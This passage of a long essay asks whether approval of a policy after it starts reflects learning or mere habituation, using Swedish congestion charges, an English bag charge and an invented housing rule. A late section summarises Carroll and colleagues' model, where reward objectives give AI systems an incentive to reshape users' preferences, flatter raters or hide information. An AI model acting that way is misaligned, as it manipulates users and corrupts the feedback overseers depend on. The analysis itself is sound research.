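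The disagreement with Eliasson is smaller than it looks. His surveys also show beliefs improving in 2006, though not by enough to explain the jump in support. His evidence against the popular explanation comes largely from later years, which a questionnaire given just after the trial could not cover. His series also tracks beliefs about congestion, so it would miss relief about parking or household budgets. Learning seems to have helped at the start but done little to keep support high afterwards.

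Growing support might partly explain even the early improvement in beliefs. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2012) describes evidence of a feedback loop in which people who like the charges become more willing to believe that they work, and this belief makes them like the charges more. Two surveys of the same people can show that approval and belief rose together, but not which rose first.

A larger study in Gothenburg supports parts of both accounts. For *The road to acceptance* (2016), Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues surveyed 4,738 people twice before the launch and once after. Respondents found the system easier to use and less harmful than they had expected. Yet their attitudes, and the changes in them, were more closely tied to abstract beliefs about the environment and their own values than to specific expected outcomes.

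### The first few days

Researchers can also separate the effect of learning from the effect of a rule simply being in force by surveying people just before and just after the rule starts, when they have had little time to learn anything. Laurin did this in the three field studies of *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), which covered San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Ontario's ban on smoking in certain places, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalised the new situation, describing it in exaggeratedly positive terms, more in the days just after it began than in the days just before.

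In a few days, people can learn little about how a bottle ban works in practice and almost nothing about its results, and opponents have little time to move away. The timing is therefore strong evidence against three of the five explanations for the housing city's rise, although resignation remains possible. Reading a lot of news coverage in the week of a launch could also have some influence, but Laurin reports further findings that rule out alternative accounts.

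The city could use this design cheaply by surveying residents in the week before the rule takes effect and again in the week after. If approval rose from 40 to 46 per cent before any flat had changed hands, experience of the allocations could hardly explain those 6 points. The other 18 points of the rise would still need explaining, and some of them might come from learning. The method would work less well for a road charge like Stockholm's, because traffic fell on the first morning and the second survey would also reflect people's experience of the charge.

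Because some rationalisation begins before a launch, comparing the two weeks would probably understate the total effect.

### When approval falls

Approval doesn't always rise after a launch or stay high once it has risen, and Sweden has examples of both.

Support for Stockholm's congestion charges reached 72 per cent in 2013, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. In January 2016 the city raised the peak charge from 2 to 3.50 euros and extended the system to the Essinge bypass, until then a free route around the centre. Support fell to 60 per cent, the first drop since the charges began. *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018) suggests several possible causes. The increase was steep, most drivers could not have noticed any gain in speed, and the city was spending the revenue on projects that few residents would benefit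 from.

Over the same period, support for charging on the bypass itself rose from 47 per cent in 2013 to 53 per cent in 2016. The reform thus raised support for the new charge while lowering support for the system as a whole. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's idea of a reference transaction could explain the lower support, since after ten years people were used to paying 2 euros a crossing and judged 3.50 against that. On this reading, getting used to a rule builds support for its existing terms and makes any change to them harder to accept. A city that adjusts its weight after every survey might lose some approval each time, whichever way the weight moves.

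In Gothenburg, support for congestion charges was just over 30 per cent in 2011 and 27 per cent shortly before the launch. Support rose after the launch, but in September 2014, after 20 months of charges, 55 per cent voted to abolish them. A poll soon after the vote found 51 per cent in favour of the charges. Politicians kept them because they needed the revenue for a package of transport projects. Support declined after they raised the charges in 2015.

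The charge's defeat in the vote was better evidence about whether it was any good than a narrow win would have been, because people get used to a charge once it is in place, which makes a defeat more surprising than a victory. The politicians had committed to the charge whatever the voters thought, so they could hardly have cited a yes vote as their reason for keeping it.

### Choosing a baseline

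Support for Stockholm's congestion charges had risen by 25 points by 2011 if measured from 2004, and by 34 if measured from 2005. Opposition grew between the decision and the launch, so 9 of those 34 points only made up lost ground. *The Stockholm congestion charges* places most of the fall in support quite late, with support at 40 per cent in the spring of both 2004 and 2005 and 36 per cent right before the start. A less careful choice of baseline could make the rise look even larger. Streetsblog's *Cure for Stockholm's Traffic Syndrome* (2006) mentions a newspaper poll in which 80 per cent of residents opposed the charges beforehand. It also mentions a poll commissioned by the Green Party that put the yes vote at 62 per cent during the trial, nine points above the eventual result.

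The earlier baseline may not be the better one. Eliasson reproduces an account by Goodwin, a transport researcher, in which road pricing usually gets decent support as a general idea, loses support over the details, and regains it once the scheme produces benefits. If that is right, people were judging an idea in 2004 and the actual scheme in 2005, so the later answers are more likely to be about the rule itself.

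However, the fall in Stockholm was steepest among people who did not expect to pay, whom the details of the tariff affected least. In Laurin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, only people whom the restriction would affect reacted against it. Eliasson suspects that the broken promise and the anti-car tone of the campaign put off people with no stake of their own. A baseline from late 2005 therefore includes a good deal of anger about how the charge came about, which could fade without anyone changing their view of the charge itself.

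The housing city has the same problem if its council fought over the weight for a year before launch. Suppose 48 per cent of residents called the rule fair when the council announced it. Then 8 of the 24 points it gained later would be a recovery from the fight. At least two surveys before the launch, as in the larger Gothenburg study, would show whether opinion was already changing. The timing of the last survey matters too. In 2017 Börjesson and Kristoffersson still described support in Stockholm as increasing, and *Long-term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reported the drop a year later.

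All these comparisons depend on people answering the same question. A 2009 Stockholm poll asked whether the charges should rise, fall or stay the same. No change was the choice of 56 per cent, and 18 per cent wanted an increase, which *The Stockholm congestion charges* counts as 74 per cent support. But the poll didn't offer abolishing the charges as an option. When a survey the next year asked about a referendum, support was 67 per cent. Gothenburg's regular polls asked how positive people were about the charges as part of the funding for a package of projects, so their results aren't directly comparable with Stockholm's or with the 2014 vote.

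Using the same wording in both surveys doesn't guarantee comparable answers either. Before Stockholm's congestion charge was launched, discussion of whether it was fair was mostly about who would gain and who would lose. Later, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, the question became what price is fair for a car trip, given that the charge exists to reduce congestion. One of the most common complaints was then that people who drove only inside the charging zone paid nothing. Someone making that complaint has accepted the principle and wants the city to apply it more consistently. A similar shift in meaning would make the housing city's two figures hard to compare.

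### Which opinion was better informed

Even with a perfect baseline, the city must still decide whether to follow the opinions people held before the charge or after it. Eliasson explains status quo bias partly by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose losses count double for a driver, and a charge of 2 euros saves her time worth 1.50. Before the launch, she sees a gain of 1.50 and a loss that feels like 4, so she opposes the charge. Afterwards, abolishing it would give her back 2 euros and take away time that now feels worth 3, so she wants to keep it. Comparing her answer with the baseline shows that she changed her mind, but neither opinion is better informed, because she knew the same facts both times.

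Eliasson finds this troubling because economists do not know how to evaluate a policy that the same population first opposes and then supports without learning anything new. He also asks whether advisers may recommend an unpopular measure on the grounds that voters will like it later. An official who answers yes would have an excuse for almost any rule that people can get used to.

Real residents do learn some things, and in Stockholm we can compare their beliefs about the congestion charges with the traffic counts. In 2005, before the launch, most people did not expect large benefits, and they were wrong. Their beliefs were most accurate in the surveys of 2006 and 2007, when support stood at 53 and then 65 per cent. By 2011, support was much higher than before the launch, but the share who said that the charges had no effect on congestion was also higher than in any earlier survey, although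 the reduction in traffic had lasted. Many people had moved house, changed jobs or forgotten what the roads used to be like. Even people who knew what the charges did to traffic still had to decide whether the charges were fair.

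## Comparisons with people who have not lived under the rule

Surveys in Stockholm alone can't separate the effect of the congestion charge from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Researchers can learn more by also surveying an unexposed population, meaning comparable people who have not lived under the charge. If opinion changes by the same amount in both groups, the charge is probably not the cause, unless news of it has reached the unexposed population.

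### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a second invented city copies the housing system, including the weight of 0.7. Just before launch, 35 per cent of its residents call the rule fair, and two years later 60 per cent do. Researchers also describe the rule to residents of a similar city that has no such system, and ask them the same question at the same times. Approval there rises from 35 to 42 per cent. The standard method for such data, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

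(60 − 35) − (42 − 35) = 18 points.

Something other than the rule, perhaps a national scandal about families in shelters, raised approval by 7 points in the city without the system. The method assumes that it raised approval by the same amount in the other city, and attributes the remaining 18 points of the increase there to exposure to the rule.

With 1,000 respondents in each of the four surveys, the effect is between about 12 and 24 points, allowing only for sampling error. That range is too narrow because it leaves out other events that affect only one city. If such events typically push two cities like these 5 points apart over two years, the range is more like 6 to 30. Surveying more cities would reduce this uncertainty much more than surveying more people in the same two.

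The main assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that approval would have changed by the same amount in both places without the rule. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether approval in the two cities moved together in several surveys before the launch. Equal approval at the start is not enough. If a quarrel over the weight had pushed approval in the first city down to 35 per cent just before launch, some of the 18-point rise would be a recovery, as some of the rise in Stockholm was.

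The comparison city also has to stay unexposed. In Herz and Taubinsky's experiments, watching other people's offers accounted for at least half of the effect of experience, so the views of people who follow the housing system in the news may already have shifted. If news coverage has a quarter of the effect of living under the rule, the same 18-point difference between the cities understates that effect, which would be 24 points. The first city would have risen by 24 points from living under the rule and 1 from other causes, and the comparison city by 6 points from news coverage and 1 from other causes.

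News coverage makes the estimate too low in this example, while migration can make it too high. If 50 opponents out of every 1,000 residents move from the first city to an equally large second one, approval becomes 36.8 per cent in the first and 33.3 per cent in the second, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by interviewing the same people each time and grouping them by where they lived at launch.

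Comparing more and less affected people within one city doesn't solve the problem of exposure, because both groups have lived under the rule. Mistra Urban Futures' *The Gothenburg congestion charge scheme* (2017) describes a survey of 3,500 car owners before the charge and a year later. Drivers who kept their habits and paid became more positive, and those who changed how they commuted became more positive still. An analyst who treated the first group as unexposed would have measured only the difference between the two groups' increases and missed the increase they shared.

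### Holding some districts back

A city that is still planning its launch can create an unexposed comparison group by staggering the rollout. It might draw lots among 12 districts and start the system in three more every six months, comparing them with the districts still waiting. Since lots decide the order, early and late districts differ only by chance, which is a better reason to expect parallel trends than any resemblance between two cities. But the last districts start only 18 months after the first, so the city can't measure a two-year effect unless it holds some districts back for longer.

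Researchers also have to avoid comparing new districts with those that started earlier. Suppose exposure adds 10 points in a district's first year and 8 in its second. If researchers compare a district in its first year with one in its second, difference-in-differences would subtract 8 from 10 and estimate the first-year effect as 2 points instead of 10.

People who are waiting may also react to the rule before it reaches them. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment by Schade and Baum in which people accepted road pricing more readily if they believed its introduction was already decided. Residents who have seen the rollout schedule believe the same about the allocator. A city could hold some districts back without promising them the system, but the uncertainty might provoke the resistance that Laurin and colleagues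 found.

If all districts share one stock of flats, a family housed under the new rule may take a flat that someone in a held-back district would have got. To prevent this, the city would have to give each district its own flats, and Boris might then win in one street and lose in the next. People in held-back districts also live close enough to hear about the system constantly. People in a distant city hear less about it, but their city is less likely to resemble the first in other ways.

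### A bag charge with an exposed comparison group

In October 2015, large shops in England had to start charging 5 pence for each new plastic bag. In *Follow the Leader?*, Larcom, Panzone and Swanson tested whether people internalised the law, that is, came to value its aim for its own sake. They surveyed about 900 people across the United Kingdom just before the charge began, and again one week and seven weeks after. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that using few bags was important to them, whatever the benefit or inconvenience.

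The comparison group consisted of people in Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland, which had introduced their own charges in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The study therefore compares people who had just become subject to a charge with people who had already been subject to one for one to four years.

In England, the average rating rose from 63.4 to 66.3 and then fell to 64.8. Elsewhere it fell from 71.5 to 70.0 and then to 68.4. Subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in England gives an effect of 4.4 points at both later surveys, and the researchers' regression gives 3.7 and then 3.4. By the seventh week, the fall outside England accounted for 3.1 of the 4.4 points.

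If opinion was falling across the whole country, subtracting that fall was right. But if Scottish and Welsh shoppers were losing enthusiasm that their own charges had produced, England was at a different stage, and subtracting their fall attributes to the English law a change that happened elsewhere. Larcom and colleagues have only one survey from before the English charge, so they can't check the earlier trends, though they report that their results changed little when they varied the groups.

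The standard errors, about 0.2 points, also look far too small. The researchers grouped errors by survey wave, and three waves are too few for that method to be reliable. If the sample matched the country's population, only about 145 people per wave lived outside England. Assuming ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error should be about 3, so chance could easily produce the whole effect.

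Behaviour changed much more than attitudes. English shoppers went from taking 2.8 new bags per trip to about 1.5, and the researchers attribute only 5 to 8 per cent of the law's effect on bag use to internalisation. Similarly, residents' orderly compliance with a city's housing rule may not mean that they have accepted it.

### Stockholm and three other cities

In spring 2011, Hamilton and colleagues gave nearly the same questionnaire to residents of Stockholm, which had a congestion charge, and of Helsinki and Lyon, which did not. They asked how people would vote in a referendum on a charge. They also described a ferry with too little room for everyone who wanted to cross, and asked which ways of allocating places were fair.

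| | Stockholm | Helsinki | Lyon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 1,837 | 1,178 | 1,500 |
| Support for the charge, leaving out "don't know" | 68% | 36% | 32% |
| Estimated support if respondents were alike | 48% | 27% | 20% |
| Fair to fill the ferry by price | 68% | 63% | 51% |
| Fair to fill it by queue | 59% | 79% | 23% |
| Fair for an authority to judge need | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| Fair to hold a lottery | 7% | 9% | 7% |

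The researchers separated experience from other differences with an ordered logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a more favourable answer on a five-step scale. The factors included car ownership, expected payments, the value people put on their time, and attitudes to the environment, taxes and pricing. With these held equal, the odds of a more favourable answer in Stockholm were about 2.9 times those in Helsinki and 4 times those in Lyon.

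The third row of the table shows this in percentages for people with the same characteristics, such as one car and no opinion on the attitude questions. Stockholm's lead is then 21 points over Helsinki and 28 over Lyon, compared with 32 and 36 in the raw figures. These are the study's estimates of the "experience effect", but their size depends on the rather arbitrary choice of a standard respondent. They may also be too low. Stockholm's residents saw the charge as better for them personally, perhaps because they had learned that it cost less than they feared, and holding self-interest equal removes that part of the effect.

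Other features of the study could make the estimates too high. Respondents in Stockholm considered abolishing a charge, while those in the other cities considered introducing one. The schemes also differed, as Helsinki's would have charged by the kilometre. Lyon also had some experience of tolls. In 1997, a toll on a new section of its ring road led to a boycott, weekly demonstrations and some wrecked toll barriers, and the memory of this may partly explain Lyon's 32 per cent.

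Stockholm's unusual support for the charge it already had does not seem to reflect a general liking for green charges. Only 47 per cent of its respondents found an environmental tax on air traffic reasonable, compared with 75 per cent in Helsinki and 65 per cent in Lyon. Support for a noise tax on the loudest vehicles was level with Helsinki's and well below Lyon's. We would expect this pattern if exposure to the charge was responsible for the support.

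The ferry answers suggest that exposure changed views of the particular scheme more than views about fair allocation. Support for the charge was 32 points higher in Stockholm than in Helsinki, but the share calling price a fair way to allocate ferry places was only 5 points higher. But the two cities without charges were 56 points apart on whether queuing is fair, so they would be a very poor pair of comparison cities for a housing rule that weighs need against waiting time.

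Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, added 3,111 respondents from Gothenburg, in separate samples taken before and after the city's charge began. Their model treats each person's answers as signs of four underlying attitudes, towards the environment, taxation, equality and pricing. It combines these attitudes with how often the person expects to pay to produce a score, then uses thresholds to convert the score into a vote, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes".

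The attitudes affected votes in broadly similar ways across the four cities, though Lyon differed somewhat. In Gothenburg, support rose from 33 to 50 per cent while the link between attitudes and votes stayed much the same. The thresholds fell, which roughly doubled the odds that a person with the same attitudes would give a more favourable answer. This effect was smaller than the gaps between Stockholm and the other two cities, though the models differ too much for a close comparison.

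Hess and Börjesson interpret the lower thresholds as acceptance of the status quo, but as in the other Gothenburg study, they may also reflect factors the questionnaire didn't measure. The model also estimates that women in Gothenburg were more environmentally minded than men in 2012 but less so in 2013. Such a reversal across a whole city in one year is hard to believe, which casts some doubt on how well the model measures stable attitudes.

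### What the 18 points contain

Even a perfect comparison would measure only the rule's influence on opinion, and an unfair rule could have produced the same 18 points. Road-charge surveys measure fairness even less directly, because they mostly ask about votes. Eliasson (2016), in *Is congestion pricing fair?*, distinguishes people's perspective as consumers, which covers things like travel costs and times, from their perspective as citizens. People may answer a referendum question from either perspective, and their answer doesn't show which.

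Subtracting the 18 points from 60 leaves 42 per cent, which is the public's real opinion only if all 18 points were habituation. If 10 of them came from residents who learned how the list works, 52 per cent of an informed public free of habituation would approve, a majority. Comparing the two cities does not show which figure is closer to the truth, because people learn about the rule and get used to it over the same two years. In Gothenburg, Börjesson and colleagues found very little learning, but residents have more to learn about a housing formula than about a toll.

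### Independent but uninformed

The main objection to relying on people who have not lived under the rule is that they may not understand what they are judging. Someone who has never seen the list in use may not realise how long Boris would wait under a weight of 0.7, just as most people in Stockholm underestimated the charge's benefits before it began.

In the three-city survey, people who would pay more for the ferry to save 20 minutes were more favourable to congestion charges. Hamilton and colleagues found this link almost as strong in Helsinki and Lyon as in Stockholm, so people who had never paid such a charge seem to have understood that it exchanges money for time. But that understanding concerns their own journeys, while judging a housing rule requires knowing how it affects strangers.

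Researchers could supply that knowledge by giving residents of both cities the same detailed report on how the formula works, who got flats, who is still waiting and what mistakes the system made. Suppose approval then rises from 42 to 50 per cent in the comparison city and falls from 60 to 57 per cent in the city with the system, because some residents there had never heard about applicants with incomplete paperwork. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 7.

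Those 7 points could come from habituation or resignation. They could also come from something people learn by living under the rule for two years that a report can't convey, such as what it is like to wait without knowing when the wait will end. Whoever writes the report can also influence the result, so supporters and opponents of the rule should both check the report.

Volunteers in the comparison city might learn more from simulated experience. They could spend a day applying the formula to 200 anonymous case files and 50 flats, and see whom it leaves out. They would understand the rule far better afterwards, but practising it could also change what they think is fair, much as Herz and Taubinsky's subjects changed their demands after 15 rounds of trading.

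The researchers could deal with this by giving people equal experience of a rival rule. They would randomly assign half the volunteers to practise with a weight of 0.7 and the other half with 0.3, then ask everyone about both. Suppose the results are:

| Group | Call 0.7 fair | Call 0.3 fair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised with 0.7 | 58% | 40% |
| Practised with 0.3 | 50% | 48% |

Practising with either rule raises approval of that rule by 8 points. Averaged over both groups, the 0.7 rule has 54 per cent approval and the 0.3 rule has 44, so the 10-point lead does not come from one rule being more familiar. Two cities could repeat the comparison on a larger scale, each living under a different rule for two years. Everyone would then have been exposed to one of the rules, but exposure would favour neither rule if people got used to both equally easily. They may not, because a score based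 mostly on years in a queue is easier to follow than one based on estimated need.

The result would also depend on which alternative the researchers chose for comparison. Börjesson, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed the same survey of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon in *Factors driving public support for road congestion reduction policies* and found that free public transport and new roads had substantially more support than congestion charges. A study that gave people equal experience of two different charges would not have shown this difference.

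## Whether the origin of an opinion discredits it

In the comparison of the two invented cities, exposure to the housing rule added 18 points to its approval. Whether the first city should disregard those points depends on whether people's approval of a rule still counts when the rule helped to cause it. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar question about states, which often cite their subjects' acceptance as proof that their rule is justified.

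### Williams's critical theory principle

Williams distinguished political rule from mere domination. The Spartans held the Helots down by force, and their success did nothing to justify it. A state claims more than success, because it also tells its subjects that they would be wrong to fight back. Williams therefore thought that a state owes each of them a justification they can accept, which he called the basic legitimation demand. (Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends the demand against critics who think it tacitly relies on moral claims that Williams wanted to avoid.)

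A state that runs the schools and the newspapers can produce the acceptance it needs. Williams therefore added the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power "does not count" if that same power produced their acceptance.

His main reason is that such a justification is circular. In Aytac's reconstruction of the argument (*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, 2021), people believe the system is just because their instructors taught them so, and they trust the instructors because the system gave those instructors authority. They have no independent way to check either belief. Some circles of this kind are harmless, such as relying on memory to check our memory, which we all do. But rulers have an interest in teaching that their rule is just, whether or not it is.

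Williams also wrote that someone who discovers that they accept a moral claim solely because somebody's power made them accept it has no reason to go on accepting it. But if Boris's sister approves of the housing list's rule only partly because she is used to it, and partly because it got a friend out of a shelter, she still has the second reason after discovering the first.

To find out whether acceptance is genuine, Williams asks whether people would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to the rulers' force. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, objects that this question often has no clear answer. Suppose a state indoctrinated a woman when she was young. Without the indoctrination, she might have rejected the state or accepted it anyway, and it is unclear which of these possible lives the test refers to. The city has the same difficulty.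 Without the 0.7 rule, it might have kept the clerks' old list, adopted a weight of 0.3 or drawn lots, and residents would have adapted to whichever it chose. A comparison city specifies one of these alternatives, but it shows only what residents would think on average.

Aytac has a different objection, that the principle detects faulty reasoning rather than domination. Imagine a ruler who discriminates against outsiders. This leads the insiders to identify with her, and they accept her justification only because they do. Her power caused their acceptance, so the principle disqualifies it, but she used that power against the outsiders and did not coerce the insiders. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who grows careless about her safety after a police officer arrests an aggressor. The officer's power influenced her beliefs, and perhaps made them worse, but he coerced only the aggressor.

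This is a problem for Williams because he wanted the principle to reveal subtle coercion. Aytac proposes to disqualify acceptance only if the power in question is its sole cause and someone exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is being judged.

### An allocator that threatens nobody

Williams's principle may apply to the housing city even though the city doesn't punish anyone for calling its rule unfair. Williams sometimes used "coercion" broadly enough to include institutions that limit the opportunities of some class of citizens without intending to. The city controls all the social housing, so Boris can't get a social flat from anyone else. If the press office also hides unfavourable results, residents lose the chance to form an informed opinion. Aytac's revised principle is meant to cover such manipulation when it depends on coercive power, as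 when a state censors the press.

Boris's sister is a harder case because she has never applied for a flat. Suppose she and Boris both approve of the rule only because they have got used to it. Under Aytac's revision, her approval would probably count and his might not, since the city exercises power over him but merely influences her. That distinction makes sense for judging whether the city dominates anyone, but their opinions are equally weak evidence that the rule is fair, because both would have come to approve of an unfair rule too.

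The feature that Aytac criticises in Williams's original principle makes the principle more useful here, because the city's problem is about knowledge. The city would have the same problem if a charity ran the allocator and nobody had to take part.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, one that people form without noticing because the alternative is out of reach. He uses the idea to argue against judging institutions by how well they satisfy people's wants, since a bad institution can do well on that measure by teaching people to want less.

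Boris resembles the fox if, after two years, he tells himself that he never really wanted a flat and that people like Ana should get all of the flats. This differs from resignation, because a resigned Boris still thinks the queue should count for more and has only stopped saying so. It also differs from habituation, which can affect a homeowner who has nothing to gain or lose from the list.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning, in which people change their minds because they have found something out. He also distinguishes it from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires, as Stoics do when they train themselves to want only what they can have. Boris might decide that resenting everyone ahead of him is ruining his life, and work at caring less. Nobody has tricked him, and he can explain what he did and why. But his contentment still isn't evidence that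 the rule is fair, because his reasons are about how to live with it.

An adaptive preference tends to disappear when the alternative becomes available, whereas people usually retain what they have learned. The city could look for this difference by switching some districts from a weight of 0.3 back to 0.7, as proposed earlier. If residents there had learned under 0.3 that the queue deserves more weight, their average favourite weight would stay near 0.46 after the switch, unless they learned something new under 0.7.

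However, a lasting opinion doesn't prove that people have learned anything. Support for Stockholm's congestion charges survived a year without them, but Eliasson found little evidence that drivers had come to support the charges because of what they learned.

### When both choices would please the chooser

Governments meet a similar problem when they use nudges, which steer people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) uses invented cases to test when this standard gives an answer. In one case, Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so his doctor texts him reminders. Before the reminders started, he already wanted to take the pills, and afterwards he is glad of the reminders, so the nudge helps him by his own judgment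 whether we use the earlier judgment or the later one.

Mary's case is harder. Her employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that one just as much. Whichever plan she gets, she will say that she is better off with it. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't be used to choose between the two plans, and suggests measuring people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

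The standard still excludes some options. Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie lunches, but her employer moved the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and now she eats salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the standard. Sunstein admits that this is not entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the problem to life-changing experiences. They argue that people might be happy with their choice either way, so their own judgment would give no unique answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that people learn what such an experience is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and that their core preferences or goals may also change. Falling in love for the first time often brings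 both changes.

Two years on a housing list are usually less dramatic, but residents might still end up content with whichever weight they had lived under, whether 0.7 or 0.3. As with Gretchen's salad, approval after deployment could then rule out a weight that people still hate after two years, but it would give no basis for choosing between weights that people can get used to.

Mary also has some special authority about whether her own health plan suits her, but residents are judging the fairness of a rule that mostly burdens other people, so their contentment can't settle whether Ana has waited too long. The city could measure welfare directly and learn how many people sleep in shelters, but it still wouldn't know how much that should count against Boris's years in the queue.

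### Eight ways to choose whose opinion counts

Carroll and colleagues, who gave the earlier examples of Alice and Bob, built a formal model to study which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system's actions move the world from one state to another and a reward function scores each step. The system looks for the plan of action, called a policy, with the highest expected total score.

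Their version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The chance of what happens next becomes

T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a),

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. If one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the system should follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which evaluations count. They compare eight ways of deciding.

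| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system accepts early objections in order to create a person who is easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system locks in old views, or makes the later person miserable |
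| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable and can still influence people |
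| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers right | The designer has to make the moral choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Inaction may be the only option |

Some existing systems have objectives similar to the first two. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time relies on each user's evaluation at the moment of the click. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers come close to using final reward, which gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter its raters or hide information from them.

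Real-time reward becomes more dangerous as a system plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it could without doing so, then influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period. As with Bob, the later gains eventually exceed the initial loss of reward. But planning over a short period isn't safe either, because a system that ignores the future may recommend clickbait without accounting for the trust it loses.

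Initial reward looks safer because the system gains nothing by making people easier to please, but the system can still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, and he then hates being one. A system that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him forever. Using only the baseline would likewise commit the city to a weight of 0.7, even if residents later found excellent reasons to reject it.

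The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. The system must choose an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. This protects every version, but it can rule out nearly every policy. Suppose the clerks' old list gave need a weight of 0.5, and we judge each weight by its distance from residents' average favourite. Before launch the average favourite is 0.7, so any weight from 0.5 to 0.9 is at least as good as the old list. After two years under 0.3, the average favourite would be 0.46, and only weights from 0.42 to 0.5 would qualify. Only 0.5 is in both ranges, so the city has to keep the old list. The later opinion rules out a change to 0.7, even though residents would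 hold that opinion only if the city had deployed 0.3.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better surveys wouldn't remove the difficulty. They acknowledge that their model has no direct way to represent a preference about being influenced. A resident might say, "I don't mind changing my mind about the queue, but I don't want it to happen through sheer familiarity." Reflective endorsement depends on judgments like this one, because it requires people to consider how their approval arose.

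### The case for trusting opinions that a rule has shaped

Every moral view has causes. Most people who oppose slavery grew up in societies that had already abolished it, and nobody thinks this discredits their view. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is false merely because of how someone came to hold it. Newey points out that even if schools use coercion to teach Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, this doesn't invalidate the law or pupils' acceptance of it. The baseline opinions have causes too, since residents formed them under the clerks' old list.

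This objection refutes any principle that rejects opinions just for having causes, but it doesn't vindicate opinions formed by habituation. Schools teach Boyle's law because experiments support it, and they would presumably teach something else if the experiments had come out differently. A pupil can check the law with a syringe and a pressure gauge. Habituation, by contrast, would have produced approval of 0.3 as readily as of 0.7, so it doesn't respond to the merits of either. Opponents of slavery can give reasons that don't mention its abolition, and residents who approve of the housing rule may be able to defend it in a similar way.

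Newey also doubts that anyone can apply such distinctions neutrally, because people tend to judge whether acceptance is genuine by their existing politics. In the city, supporters of the rule will call the rise in approval learning, and opponents will call it habituation. Both should have to examine the opinions they like as strictly as the ones they don't. The same scrutiny would find problems with the baseline too, but familiarity with the clerks' list would at least not tend to make people favour the new rule.

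People who have lived under the rule also know things about it that outsiders don't, so if the city ignored them, it would ignore the people who know most about it. But residents have experienced only one rule, and each of them from only one place on the list. After two years under 0.7, they have learned little about how 0.3 would feel. Those two years may also have changed what they care about, and they may not be able to tell whether they approve because of what they learned or because of that change.

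Cushman (2020) offers a bolder defence in *Rationalization is rational*. Rationalisation means inventing, after an action, beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable, and then adopting them. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, and those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more. Cushman argues that rationalisation is useful on average, even though this example looks like a plain mistake. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped our instincts, habits and social norms to serve us well, but these guide us without our knowing the reasons. When we make up reasons for what they lead us to do, we extract some of the information they contain.

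Cushman's example of a norm is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but the women who follow the taboo don't know this precisely. A mother who rationalises her obedience may conclude that these fish are dangerous, and then keep them away from sick people as well. But she will be wrong about a few harmless related species that the taboo also covers.

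Residents of the city might learn in the same way. After watching flats go to people from shelters, they may conclude that life in a shelter is worse than they had thought, and they may be right. But Cushman's argument depends on selection having made the norm useful, and a two-year-old weight that began as a political compromise has not been through that selection. Even long survival would be doubtful evidence of fairness, since a caste system can last for centuries by serving the people at the top.

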